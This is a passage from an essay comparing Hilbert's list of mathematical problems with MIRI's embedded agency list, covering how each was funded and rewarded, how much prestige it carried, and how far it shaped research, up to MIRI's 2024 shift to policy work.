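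According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's grant write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the technical advisers thought that the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. They also agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, a deep learning system has just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that condition looks more likely than it did in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. Its reasons included MIRI's early work on describing the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and the chance that MIRI's research would improve.

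In these verdicts, the reviewers were judging how much the research was worth, not whether a problem had been solved. Referees of a solution to Hilbert's 7th problem would not have had to judge its worth, because the problem's place on the list had already established that it mattered. Even when a theorem in MIRI's papers was correct, a reviewer still asked what it was for. In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable on the whole, but added that the reviewers' doubts might mean it had explained itself badly, or that the importance of its results was hard to assess from the papers alone.

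That second possibility is serious for a list of open problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted Alpöge's result in one day without talking to him. If people can see why a result matters only after long discussions with those who produced it, few outsiders will ever recognise it, and those who do will mostly have learnt to see the subject as the result's authors do.

Open Philanthropy was more favourable a year later. In 2017 it recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, having received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher whom its advisers respected. It said that in 2016 it had doubted the value of MIRI's approach and found the technical quality hard to judge. Its new view was also a judgement about the quality of the work. Logical induction probably impressed an outsider because it has a short criterion, a proof that something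 meets it, and links to a theory of betting that many researchers already know.

### Would an unreadable proof help?

If an AI system produced millions of lines of Lean code about embedded agents and every checker accepted them, the value of the code for a list meant for deconfusion would depend mostly on the statement it proved.

A proof that nobody understood might still help a good deal if people could read the statement it proved. If a theorem showed that no computable agent can have three particular properties, each of which seems obviously desirable, researchers could stop looking for such an agent and ask which property to give up. Sawin and Demski's impossibility result did much the same for logical uncertainty in 2013, and it would have ruled out the same proposals even if nobody had been able to follow its proof. A positive result could help too. The logical induction criterion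 can be stated in one sentence to anyone who knows what a trader is, and people can reason with it without having studied the algorithm that meets it.

An unreadable *definition* would be much less useful. If the system defined a good counterfactual in 5,600 lines that no one could follow, and then proved that some agent reasons by it, the agent might behave well. But researchers would still lack what they were missing before, a concept they could apply to the next problem.

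In some cases, the proof removes confusion that the result alone would not. If a checker had only confirmed that the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the five dollars, researchers would have known that the design was faulty, but they might well have blamed the length of the search or looked for a bug in the code. To find the real cause, they would have had to read the argument.

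## Prestige and reward

Solving a hard problem can take years that a capable researcher could spend on something else. A list can make the attempt more attractive by attaching rewards to its problems. If the list's author is eminent, people who solve a problem can expect an eminent reader. The wider community can give them honours, from a good reputation to a medal, and someone can offer them money. Hilbert offered no money, and the honours came later from other people, so at first his list had to rely on his own reputation to attract mathematicians.

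### Hilbert's name

Hilbert was 38 when he spoke in Paris, and according to Gray he was already the leading mathematician in Germany. He had made his name by solving the major problems of invariant theory, the study of expressions that keep their value when you change coordinates. He had then written a long report on number theory and, in 1899, a short book on the foundations of geometry. Hurwitz told him that the book had opened "an immeasurable field" of research on axioms, far beyond geometry.

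Much of the list came from subjects Hilbert had worked in, so readers had good reason to believe him when he wrote that a question about numbers or axioms deserved years of work. He was also young enough to judge many of the answers himself, and he lived until 1943.

Göttingen also helped, because people wanted to go there. In 1904 Sergei Bernstein, a young Russian, travelled there from Paris to present his work on the 19th problem. The problem is whether the solutions of certain equations are always analytic, meaning that near any point a power series describes them exactly. Bernstein proved this for equations in two variables, provided that the solution was already fairly smooth. His success did not get him a post at home. Russian universities did not accept foreign doctorates, so when he returned in 1905 he had to start again with a master's degree.

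Gray writes that Ludwig Bieberbach, whom he calls opportunistic and power-seeking, took up Hilbert's problems for the fame they could bring. Bieberbach worked on the 18th problem, part of which concerns the symmetries of patterns that repeat in every direction. He proved that there are only finitely many kinds of such symmetry in any given dimension. There are 17 in the plane and 219 in ordinary space. Gray's account of his motive is a historian's judgement and hard to confirm a century later, but it is plausible that an ambitious young man would choose a problem that Hilbert had just advertised.

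It is harder to say how much of a solver's fame came from the list. Some of the problems were already famous, and anyone who settled the Riemann hypothesis would have become famous without Hilbert's list. Andrew Wiles became famous in the 1990s for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hilbert had left out. The 3rd problem is a better test. Hardly anyone noticed Birkenmajer's earlier solution for more than a century, whereas Dehn used his to qualify as a university teacher and is still famous for it. The comparison is imperfect because Birkenmajer did not publish and Dehn's invariant turned out to be useful elsewhere. But Birkenmajer might well have published if a leading mathematician had been asking for the answer.

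### The honours class

In 1944, Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl wrote that a mathematician who solved one of the problems passed into the "honors class" of the profession. The distinction was informal, with no committee or application process.

The prestige of Hilbert's problems grew with time. After the Second World War, according to Gray, several schools of mathematicians competed to be seen as Hilbert's heirs. The most powerful advocate for number theory and algebra was Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under a single invented name. One of them, André Weil, wrote in 1947 that mathematicians live on great problems as on their daily bread, and he singled out Hilbert's 5th, the Riemann hypothesis and part of the 12th. The reputation of Hilbert's problems rose with Bourbaki's, and the unsolved ones gained extra prestige because they had remained open for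 so long. Jean-Pierre Serre, who won a Fields Medal in 1954, recalled that as a young man he had badly wanted to solve the 5th but made no progress.

Failed attempts by strong mathematicians probably explain much of a problem's prestige. Each failure makes the problem look harder and its eventual solution more impressive, but only if people can tell that the attempt failed. If Serre could have published an arguable answer to Hilbert's 5th problem that half his colleagues accepted, his difficulty with it would have added much less to its prestige.

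The formal honours came last. In 1966 Paul Cohen received a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, for showing that the standard axioms cannot settle Cantor's hypothesis or prove the axiom of choice. People still dispute whether Cohen answered Hilbert's 1st problem, but the committee only had to decide that his theorems were outstanding. That is easier to decide when a question has produced exact theorems, even if it is unclear how they relate to the original question.

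### A million dollars each

On 24 May 2000, again in Paris, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems, one of which, the Riemann hypothesis, was also on Hilbert's list. Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles explain in *The Millennium Prize Problems* that the institute wanted to record some of the hardest problems mathematicians were already struggling with, rather than define new challenges as Hilbert had done. It also wanted to show the public that mathematics still had hard open problems. The institute therefore gained prestige mostly from problems that were already famous, whereas Hilbert's own reputation had added to the prestige of his.

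Because money was at stake, the institute asked a specialist to write an official description of each problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) then set out what a winner has to do:

- The solution must be complete and must answer the official description. A paper on a closely related question doesn't count.
- It must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, although the institute may relax this if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.
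- At least two years must pass after publication, and the solution must gain general acceptance among mathematicians.
- If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts. It then decides whether to pay, and it does not have to give reasons.

If a counterexample shows only that a conjecture needs a small repair, the institute may give the person who found it a modest sum from other funds, rather than from the million-dollar prize.

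Hilbert's list had no such rules, and some of the confusion around it might have been avoidable. But the rules could not have prevented the worst mistake in the list's history, since under them Plemelj could have collected a million dollars in 1910 for his flawed solution to the 21st problem.

An official description can also miss what people meant. Under Charles Fefferman's description, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, can be solved in any of four ways. Two require a proof that a smooth flow stays smooth for ever if no outside force acts on it. The other two require an example that breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that used such a force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explained that this solved the problem as written but not as many experts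 imagined it. They usually left the force out because they assumed it made no difference. On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no force, which satisfies both versions. In the ten weeks between the two proofs, mathematicians could still argue that a correct solution to a very carefully stated problem had relied on a loophole.

### What the money does

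The million dollars may matter less than it seems. When the institute judges whether a solution is generally accepted, it may consider the awards the solution has already received, so the money tends to follow the honours. Arthur Jaffe, who led the institute when it announced the prizes, told Harvard Magazine that the financial incentive was secondary. "If you solve one of these problems, you become immortal," he said. Grigori Perelman, the only person awarded a prize so far, refused it in 2010, objecting that the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on. Perelman had started work on the Poincaré conjecture, which characterises the three-dimensional sphere, in the 1990s, before there was a prize.

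The quarrel over Navier–Stokes was also about credit rather than money. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Buckmaster accused the company of turning to the force term only after it heard about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denied seeing. He also insisted that the key ideas belonged to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but describes the result as the work of both mathematicians and AI models. It is unclear who enters the honours class in such a case.

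A prize can also restrict what goes on a list. Scientific American argues that an open-ended item such as Hilbert's 23rd, on developing the calculus of variations, is unreasonable when a fortune depends on reaching a defined endpoint. If the institute had offered a million dollars for it, anyone with a modest improvement could have applied, and the institute would have had to pay or say how large an improvement had to be. Setting that threshold would have changed the problem. Yet the calculus of variations has developed greatly since 1900, partly because of Hilbert's challenge, so an item unsuited to a prize may still have done some good.

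This is a good argument against paying for the *completion* of an open-ended task, but a prize can also reward the best contribution. In the 18th century, the academies of Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg set a question, allowed up to two years, and gave a medal or money for the best essay. In his history of such prizes for Carlson and colleagues, Gray reports that the first topic of the reorganised Berlin academy, for 1745, was "On electricity". The next year it asked for the laws that the wind would follow if the sea covered the whole Earth. Jean d'Alembert won against ten other entries, with the first essay to make general use of partial differential equations in physics. The prize worked without anyone having to finish the theory of the wind, but the academy needed a deadline and a jury that the competitors trusted.

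Sometimes you can also make a programme definite enough for a prize. One Millennium problem, similar in aim to Hilbert's 6th, asks for a rigorous version of a quantum theory that physicists already use. Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official description, made the problem more definite by citing published axioms that the theory must satisfy.

### What researchers have measured

There are good studies of what prizes do to research, but they concern prizes for finished work and not lists of open problems.

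*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) examines how winning the Fields Medal affects mathematicians. It compares 47 medallists with 43 contenders, who had won other major prizes and whose early work was heavily cited. Ordinary mathematicians would be a poor comparison because they publish far less than medallists. Contenders are a better one because luck affects who wins, since the medal goes to only a handful of people every four years, all of them about 40 or younger. Oded Schramm, for example, was born three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002, when by one account he would almost certainly have won.

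Until the year of the medal, medallists and contenders both published three or four papers a year. Afterwards the medallists' output fell by roughly a fifth relative to the contenders'. Before the medal, about 5% of the papers in either group were far from the author's usual subjects. Later this rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists. Borjas and Doran estimate that these moves account for about half of the fall in output, because it takes longer to write a paper in an unfamiliar subject. This isn't obviously a loss. Stephen Smale won the medal for work in topology, then turned to oscillators, which a young physicist thought absurdly elementary, and helped to lay the mathematical foundations of chaos theory.

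The study covers what people do after they have won, but a problem list mainly influences people who hope to win. Comparing winners with near-winners can't measure how hard that hope made both groups work. At most, the study suggests that a field shouldn't rely on whoever solves its most celebrated problem to develop the subject afterwards.

Borjas and Doran argue that knowing somebody was working on Hilbert's 8th problem would hardly affect the medal committee's decision, because the committee can't tell in advance whether the proof will be correct. They contrast this with economics, where a promising research agenda can produce good papers whatever the data show. If they are right, mathematical honours go to results rather than agendas, which puts any list made up of agendas at a disadvantage.

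A prize could affect a whole subject differently. It might attract people to a topic, or it might lead them to think that the best work there is over. Serre thought something like the second had happened to Hilbert's 5th problem, whose solution he said had "all but killed the problem". Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, tested the two possibilities on 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines, using 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way for ten years before the prize but had not won one.

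Ten years after the prize, the winning topics were ahead on every measure:

| Yearly measure | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Highly cited scientists from the discipline | 47% |
| Scientists who continued to publish on it | 55% |

These are averages, and about 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow the topics they were matched with, so a case like the 5th problem is not unusual. Research funding did not explain the difference, at least among topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Topics grew more if the prize was for recent work, was specific to one discipline, or came with money, but the money made only a small difference to citations.

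Jin and colleagues say their design establishes a statistical link, not a cause. Prize committees include experts who may pick topics that are about to take off, and matching topics on past growth cannot rule this out. They also linked prizes to topics loosely, counting a topic as a winner if the laureate had published at least ten papers on it, whether or not the prize was for that work.

Even a causal result about prizes would not transfer directly to a problem list, because newcomers can see from a prize that somebody has succeeded in a topic, whereas nobody has yet solved an open problem. If anything carries over, it may be that respect within a discipline attracts people more than cash does, which fits Hilbert's list fairly well.

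### Rewards for work on embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant had much less prestige to lend their list than Hilbert did. Garrabrant was first author on the logical induction paper, and alignment researchers knew MIRI well. Few mathematicians did, however, and outside reviewers had doubted the value of MIRI's agenda only two years earlier.

Within their own community, however, the embedded agency list was a success. In the winter of 2019–20, users of LessWrong voted on the best posts of 2018. Each voter had 500 points, and the number needed for a vote rose steeply with its strength. Of the 430 people who could vote, 59 did. They ranked "Embedded Agents", the opening post of the series, first out of 75 posts, with a score of 209 against 183 for the runner-up. It also came first among members of the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment researchers. The organisers thought the ranking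 was accurate to within about ten places, but that the top posts were unlikely to have ended up much lower. (Ngo's post on realism about rationality came 55th, after one voter used 465 points against it.) Demski and Garrabrant later received $200 each.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the embedded agency series one of two first prizes of $7,500 in the last round of their AI Alignment Prize (*Announcement*). That round attracted ten entries in the second half of 2018. In the previous round, they gave first prize to another research agenda, by Vanessa Kosoy.

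All of this rewarded people for posing problems, which has an old precedent. The historian Adolf Harnack wrote that the 18th-century public awaited an academy's question more eagerly than the answer, because setting a good question was the real proof of mastery. But Hilbert's list also made people famous for solving its problems. A reader of the embedded agency list in 2018 could see that a clear account of what nobody understands would win respect, but had no example of what solving one of the ten problems would bring.

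The embedded agency list also counts for little in a university. Demski and Garrabrant published it on blogs and forums and then as a preprint, never in a journal, so a student who cites it has to persuade a supervisor that the problem matters. Some related results have appeared at academic conferences. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented their solution to the grain of truth problem at a leading conference on uncertainty in AI, and a short version of the logical induction paper appeared at a conference on rationality and knowledge. Both benefited from being connected to an older field.

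For several years the most useful reward was a salary from MIRI, partly funded by Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Those salaries have mostly gone, since MIRI turned to policy and public communication and parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024. People who work on these questions now tend to depend on small nonprofits, fellowships and personal grants, or do the work during a doctorate, as Wyeth did at the University of Waterloo. AI companies employ many alignment researchers, but mostly to study and train actual models. A good theorist who chooses embedded agency probably gives up a better-paid and more secure job.

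None of the ten problems on the embedded agency list has a recognised solution, so nobody seems to have made a career by solving one. Garrabrant comes closest, but logical induction appeared two years before the list, so it helped give the list its standing rather than gaining standing from it. Leike later led alignment teams at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, but by then he was much better known for training AI systems with human feedback than for reflective oracles.

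A small community can still motivate people. The learned world of the 18th century was small too, and a question from the Berlin academy often drew about a dozen entries, roughly as many as the AI Alignment Prize drew. Leonhard Euler won twelve academy prizes. But he also had an academy salary for most of his life, and a jury decided each competition, whereas researchers on embedded agency have not had either salaries or juries for long.

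Researchers working on the embedded agency list also lack a way to turn respect into anything else. Bernstein could carry his reputation from one place to another, even if the Russian authorities made him repeat his degrees, because any mathematician could look up Hilbert's 19th problem and check what he had proved. If every regular reader of LessWrong agreed that somebody had solved corrigibility, a university considering hiring that person would still have to take the readers' word for it.

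## Did the lists change what people worked on?

A problem list sets the agenda only if it changes what people work on or how soon they work on it. People often credit a list with setting the agenda when it has done less.

Predicting what a field will do is different from affecting it, and Hilbert was not a very good forecaster. According to Graves (2001), in *The Hilbert Challenge*, a review of Gray's book about the problems, Hilbert expected the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps Fermat's Last Theorem, to be solved before the 7th problem. Gelfond and Schneider solved the 7th in 1934, about sixty years before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open after both. These errors don't count against Hilbert's influence, since someone can change what a field works on without predicting which problems will be solved first.

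A list can also include problems that people are already working on. Mathematicians would surely have kept trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis without Hilbert's list. A list may also supply only vocabulary, so someone who writes "Hilbert's 8th problem" didn't necessarily get the problem from Hilbert.

The most direct evidence that a list influenced research is testimony from people who say they took up a problem because it was on the list. An increase in work on the listed problems after publication is also evidence. But that increase might have happened anyway, so you need a comparison with problems of similar importance that the list left out. Jin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for scientific prizes. Nobody appears to have done the same for Hilbert's problems, so the case for his influence rests mostly on the histories of particular people and subjects.

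### Who took up Hilbert's problems

Sergei Bernstein, who solved the 19th problem for two variables, is probably the best early example of the list's influence, since he was working in Paris and not under Hilbert. According to Gray, many German physics textbooks assumed that certain partial differential equations (equations about how a quantity varies in several directions at once) have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians had known since the 1870s that this is false in general. Hilbert proposed that it is true if the equations are smooth enough, and asked for a proof. In Gray's view, this reopened the whole topic, and much of the later theory goes back to work that the 19th problem inspired.

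Physics depends on these equations, so mathematicians would have returned to them eventually. Hilbert may still have made a significant difference by influencing when they did and which question they asked.

Algebraic number theory is the other standard example, and Gray thinks Hilbert's problems "surely animated" its development. In 1920 Teiji Takagi proved the central results of class field theory, the subject that grew out of the 12th problem. Emil Artin came across Takagi's work in 1923 and built on it, which enabled Helmut Hasse, who had already solved the 11th problem, to solve the 9th in 1927.

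But it is hard to show that the list caused any of this. Takagi was studying under Hilbert in Göttingen in 1900, so he could have learnt what Hilbert cared about without reading the paper. In the 12th problem, Hilbert revived a dream of Leopold Kronecker's, and Hilbert's version of it was misleading. Gray says Artin found Takagi's work "almost by accident". This history is good evidence that Hilbert influenced number theory as a teacher and writer, but weaker evidence that the list did.

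The people who solved the 10th problem describe coming to it in different ways. In 1944 the logician Emil Post wrote that the problem "begs for an unsolvability proof". Martin Davis, then a student of Post's, read this and later said that it began a lifelong obsession. Julia Robinson reached the subject through a question of Alfred Tarski's about which sets of numbers can be defined by equations. Yuri Matiyasevich got the problem from his adviser in 1965, and recalls being told that it was Hilbert's tenth but that this didn't matter for him.

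So the list helped recruit at least one of them, 44 years after Hilbert published it and through another logician's remark. Post might have found a different example if Hilbert had never asked about equations, because by then logicians wanted a natural problem from ordinary mathematics that no program could solve. This one was easy to state, and Hilbert had made it well known.

Ludwig Bieberbach published a study of the problems' influence as early as 1930. He had made his name by solving part of the 18th problem, so he was not a neutral judge.

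### Hilbert's own students

Hilbert seems to have done little to direct his students towards his problems, though he had the opportunity. He supervised about seventy doctorates, and Göttingen's prestige brought him some of the best young mathematicians in Europe. A few did work on the list, including Max Dehn, who solved the 3rd problem, and Georg Hamel, who wrote his thesis on the 4th. But Graves mentions Hilbert's "restraint" in suggesting the problems to students, and Gray says that most of the students worked on other things, as Hilbert often did himself.

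In the early 1900s many of Hilbert's students took up what mathematicians now call Hilbert space, an idea that came out of his research on integral equations between 1903 and 1910. A Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions, and a single point in it can stand for a whole function, but you can still measure lengths and angles much as in Euclid's geometry. The idea belongs to functional analysis, which studies the properties of sets of functions.

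Hilbert's list has no problem in functional analysis. Grattan-Guinness finds this surprising because such ideas were already circulating in the 1890s. Within a few years of the Paris lecture, Hilbert and his students were spending much of their time on the subject, which counts against the view that the list set the agenda.

### Fields that grew without a listed problem

Grattan-Guinness names three other branches of mathematics for which Hilbert stated no problems: matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic. He doesn't blame Hilbert for this. He judges what people then thought important by a vast German encyclopaedia of mathematics, begun in the mid-1890s under Hilbert's colleague Felix Klein. It had no articles explicitly on matrix theory or mathematical logic, and only a few on topics in statistics. All three became popular later, especially from the 1920s.

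Logic is a partial exception. Hilbert's 2nd problem was to prove that arithmetic is consistent, and his later work on such proofs did much to shape the field. But the list had almost no influence on statistics. The new subjects also helped solve several of Hilbert's problems. The 10th could not be solved until logicians had defined what an algorithm is, so its solution depended on a field that the list had hardly mentioned.

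Some of the omissions are harder to excuse. Hilbert left electromagnetism out of his call for axioms of physics, although it had long been a major area of mathematical research. Another Göttingen colleague, Emil Wiechert, had even surveyed it in 1899 for the same ceremony that Hilbert wrote his book on geometry for. Hilbert also included few questions about topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, which became one of the most important branches of twentieth-century mathematics. In his book, Gray tries to imagine the survey that Poincaré might have given instead.

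These cases show that a field could flourish without Hilbert's help, but not what would have happened to the problems he listed without the list. Comparing individual problems is a better way to judge that, and the obvious one to start with is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hilbert praised but didn't list. In 1908 the Göttingen Academy announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof, using money Paul Wolfskehl had left in his will. Hundreds of attempts arrived within a year, mostly from amateurs. Wiles, who proved the theorem, has said he found the problem in a library book when he was ten.

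The comparison isn't clean, because Hilbert's praise may have helped and anyone can understand the statement. The Poincaré conjecture is a better comparison in one respect, because Poincaré raised it only in 1904, too late for Hilbert to list or praise it in 1900. Topologists still spent most of a century on it.

Famous problems seem to have attracted people whether or not Hilbert listed them. If his list made a difference, it was more likely to problems such as the 3rd or the 13th, which few people would otherwise have come across.

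### What Atiyah and Arnold said

Vladimir Arnold, who helped to settle the 13th problem as a student of Kolmogorov's, and Michael Atiyah, one of the leading geometers of the century, were both sceptical about the list's influence. Atiyah wrote that people can exaggerate the influence of the problems, and that Hilbert's own work "had much more influence". Arnold said that Hilbert had tried to predict and influence the development of mathematics, but that the influence of Poincaré and Hermann Weyl was "much deeper". The applied mathematician Philip Davis (2000) quotes both remarks in *The Sayings of the Fathers*. They come from *Mathematics: Frontiers and Perspectives*, a volume that the International Mathematical Union commissioned for the year 2000 and that Arnold and Atiyah edited with Peter Lax and Barry Mazur.

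Neither Atiyah nor Arnold gives evidence in the passages that Davis quotes, but Atiyah's remark fits what Hilbert's students did. Arnold was instead comparing Hilbert's attempt to steer mathematics with the influence of two other people. He could be right even if the list changed many careers, because the topology that Poincaré founded was so important that it could have had an even larger effect.

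Hilbert's list plainly encouraged other mathematicians to write lists of their own, whatever it did for the 23 problems. It inspired their book, according to its preface, and Arnold had suggested to the contributors that they might draw up lists of great problems for the next century. Several did, including Richard Stanley with 25 problems, Stephen Smale with 18, Vaughan Jones with 10, and Peter Sarnak with 14 conjectures. Davis guessed that at least a hundred excellent papers would come out of these lists.

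### Problems that MIRI already had

Most of the embedded agency list was already familiar in 2018 to the people who would go on to work on it. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, published that March, seven months before the series began, sorted the institute's work under the same four subproblems, with one named slightly differently. The post mentions most of the ten open problems. It also includes Garrabrant's forecasts of progress for the rest of the year, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He forecast a 3 for decision theory and world-models, and a 2 for robust delegation and subsystem alignment. He and Soares had rated progress on world-models a 5 for both 2015 and 2016, the years that led up to logical induction, but a 2 for 2017.

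The embedded agency list showed outsiders how MIRI had already organised its research, rather than reorganising it. Demski and Garrabrant's bibliography for the series confirms this, citing work on updateless decision theory from 2009, on ontological crises from 2011, on corrigibility from 2014 and on adversarial optimisers from 2016.

Hilbert also listed old problems, and including them doesn't by itself rule out influence. But his problems came from all over mathematics, and most of his readers had never worked on most of them. To set an agenda in the same way, Demski and Garrabrant's list had to reach people outside the small group already working on its problems.

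### Who took up the embedded agency list

The embedded agency list gave people a vocabulary. LessWrong's topic page on embedded agency has 87 posts, the latest from September 2024. Eight belong to the series, counting the 2020 update, and eight are older. Two of the older posts date from 2009, so someone tagged them long after they were written.

Of the remaining 71 posts, 13 are about Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant introduced in 2020. A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something an agent could do, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each entry is the world that results. Several different tables can often describe the same set of possible worlds, so researchers can study the boundary between the agent and its environment, which AIXI assumes. This is a real attempt to deal with Emmy's lack of fixed input and output channels, but Garrabrant helped to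 write the embedded agency list and didn't need to read it to know what to work on.

Of the other 58 posts, five date from 2019 and 18 from 2023, so interest seems to have grown. But the label is loose, covering posts about quantum mechanics, the free energy principle in neuroscience, and a method for training AI systems to be honest. Citations and reading lists are weak evidence for the same reason. A paper can cite the series just to define "embedded agent", and a course can assign it as an introduction without leading anyone to work on logical updatelessness.

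*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four others, concerns the only open problem the list gives under subsystem alignment. It introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for an optimiser that another optimiser finds in its search. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. The paper was already under way when the embedded agency series appeared, so it is less clearly the list's greatest success than it first seems. MIRI's 2018 fundraising post announced it as forthcoming under the title "The Inner Alignment Problem", and Demski and Garrabrant, who also co-wrote the paper in Garrabrant's case, at first cited it as a draft. The paper also influenced the list, whose later text uses the paper's terms.

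John Wentworth is a more promising case because he didn't write the list. In 2019 he published "Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem" in June, "Embedded Agency via Abstraction" in August and "Humans Are Embedded Agents Too" in December. He made abstraction the centre of his own research programme. In his sense, it is about which details of a system you can ignore and still predict the system's effects on things far from it. This is close to multi-level modelling, which perhaps offered newcomers less than any other problem on the list. The titles show that he was thinking about Demski and Garrabrant's problems within a year, but not that he would have worked on something else without the list. The first title suggests that he saw the same difficulties in other subjects.

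A few people did take on a problem from the embedded agency list, as Bernstein took on Hilbert's 19th. Joshua Hickman's proposed resolution of spurious counterfactuals, from December 2021, was the first of three posts on the subject in about three months. Readers gave them 15, 2 and 5 points, compared with 228 for the opening post of the embedded agency series. In November 2023 Johannes Mayer published a post titled "Would this be Progress in Solving Embedded Agency?" The question is reasonable because the list doesn't define progress, whereas Dehn probably wouldn't have needed to ask it about Hilbert's problem on tetrahedra.

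The comparison with what Demski and Garrabrant left out is even less favourable. Research that deals directly with trained AI systems has grown enormously since 2018, while agent foundations is still tiny. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned for about 35 people at a five-day conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. About seven times as many mathematicians came to the 1900 congress in Paris, which was poorly attended.

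This is partly unfair to the embedded agency list, because applied alignment research offers salaries and models to experiment on. But mathematicians in 1900 also had easier things to work on than Hilbert's problems. A list that only keeps people interested in a subject they already like has not set an agenda.

### MIRI keeps its research private

On 22 November 2018, two weeks after the afterword to the series appeared, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results inside the institute by default. One reason, according to Soares (2018) in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, was that researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain and defend half-formed ideas. He also worried that insights into alignment could help people build more powerful AI, and had found that researchers avoided some lines of thought for fear of where they might lead. MIRI would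 release a result only if someone decided that it should, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Embedded agency remained "a major focus", according to Soares, and the list was already public. But the new policy was nearly the opposite of what you would do to get strangers to work on your problems. Soares expected it to hinder MIRI in attracting and evaluating new researchers, getting useful criticism from outside, and raising money. He accepted these drawbacks because MIRI's aim, he wrote, was to make progress on alignment directly, rather than to do "outreach" or build up the field.

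Soares supported this with an example from history. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could safely ignore the notes and wait for the equations, and he regarded MIRI's current work as comparable to Faraday's notes. But Maxwell could write the equations only because he had read Faraday, and a policy of keeping MIRI's notes private makes it harder for an outsider to do the same with them.

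One result Soares mentions would have interested readers of the embedded agency list. He had "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. The problem is closely related to Vingean reflection. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

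The policy seems to have had some of the drawbacks that Soares predicted. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) says that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He thinks this slows it down significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He also says it was never clear to him what would have happened if MIRI had come up with something good enough.

### Where MIRI's theorists went

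MIRI itself didn't stay focused on the embedded agency list for long either. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon describes agent foundations as a focus from 2013. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put its main effort into a different, engineering-heavy programme, which Soares hoped would clear up the same confusions. This shift had already begun when the list appeared. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed". For the next two years MIRI supported both kinds of research on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan.

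In 2023 MIRI decided that governments were more likely to halt the development of dangerous AI than researchers were to solve alignment in time. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority. MIRI (2024) then announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. The leadership considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both.

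MIRI gave up on the problems mainly because AI was advancing quickly, not because anyone had shown that they were confused or unimportant, so its decision is weaker evidence against them than it might seem. Duleba, who had left MIRI by then, writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that the institute never stopped doing technical research, but that it is now a much smaller part of its work.

The theorists mostly continued the same work. Demski asked readers to support him through small monthly payments and said he expected to keep working on agent foundations, with tiling agents as his main programme. He later joined Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat at an organisation called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists five members, including himself, and says they will continue "in the spirit of" the MIRI team and plan to hire more people.

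Their persistence is impressive, but it says little about the list's influence, since two of the five wrote it.

### Is eight years too short?

Perhaps it is simply too early to tell. The embedded agency list is eight years old, and Hilbert's list would not have looked like the agenda for a century in 1908. By then, however, people had done quite a lot with it:

| Year | Problem | What happened |
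|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 3rd | Dehn solved it |
| 1904 | 1st | Ernst Zermelo proved a second claim in the problem, about putting the real numbers in order |
| 1904 | 19th | Bernstein proved it for two variables |
| 1907 | 22nd | Paul Koebe and Poincaré independently proved the version for one variable |
| 1908 | 18th | Bieberbach settled the part about symmetries (Graves dates this to 1910) |
| 1908 | 21st | Josip Plemelj published a proof that mathematicians accepted until the 1980s |

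After this, progress was slow until the 1920s. John von Neumann and Lev Pontryagin settled special cases of the 5th problem in 1933 and 1934, but the usual version wasn't solved until 1952. Masayoshi Nagata answered the 14th in 1959. The median solution date for the seven problems that the Simons Foundation counts as resolved is also 1959, nearly six decades after the lecture. At that pace, nobody should expect any of the ten embedded agency problems to have been solved yet.

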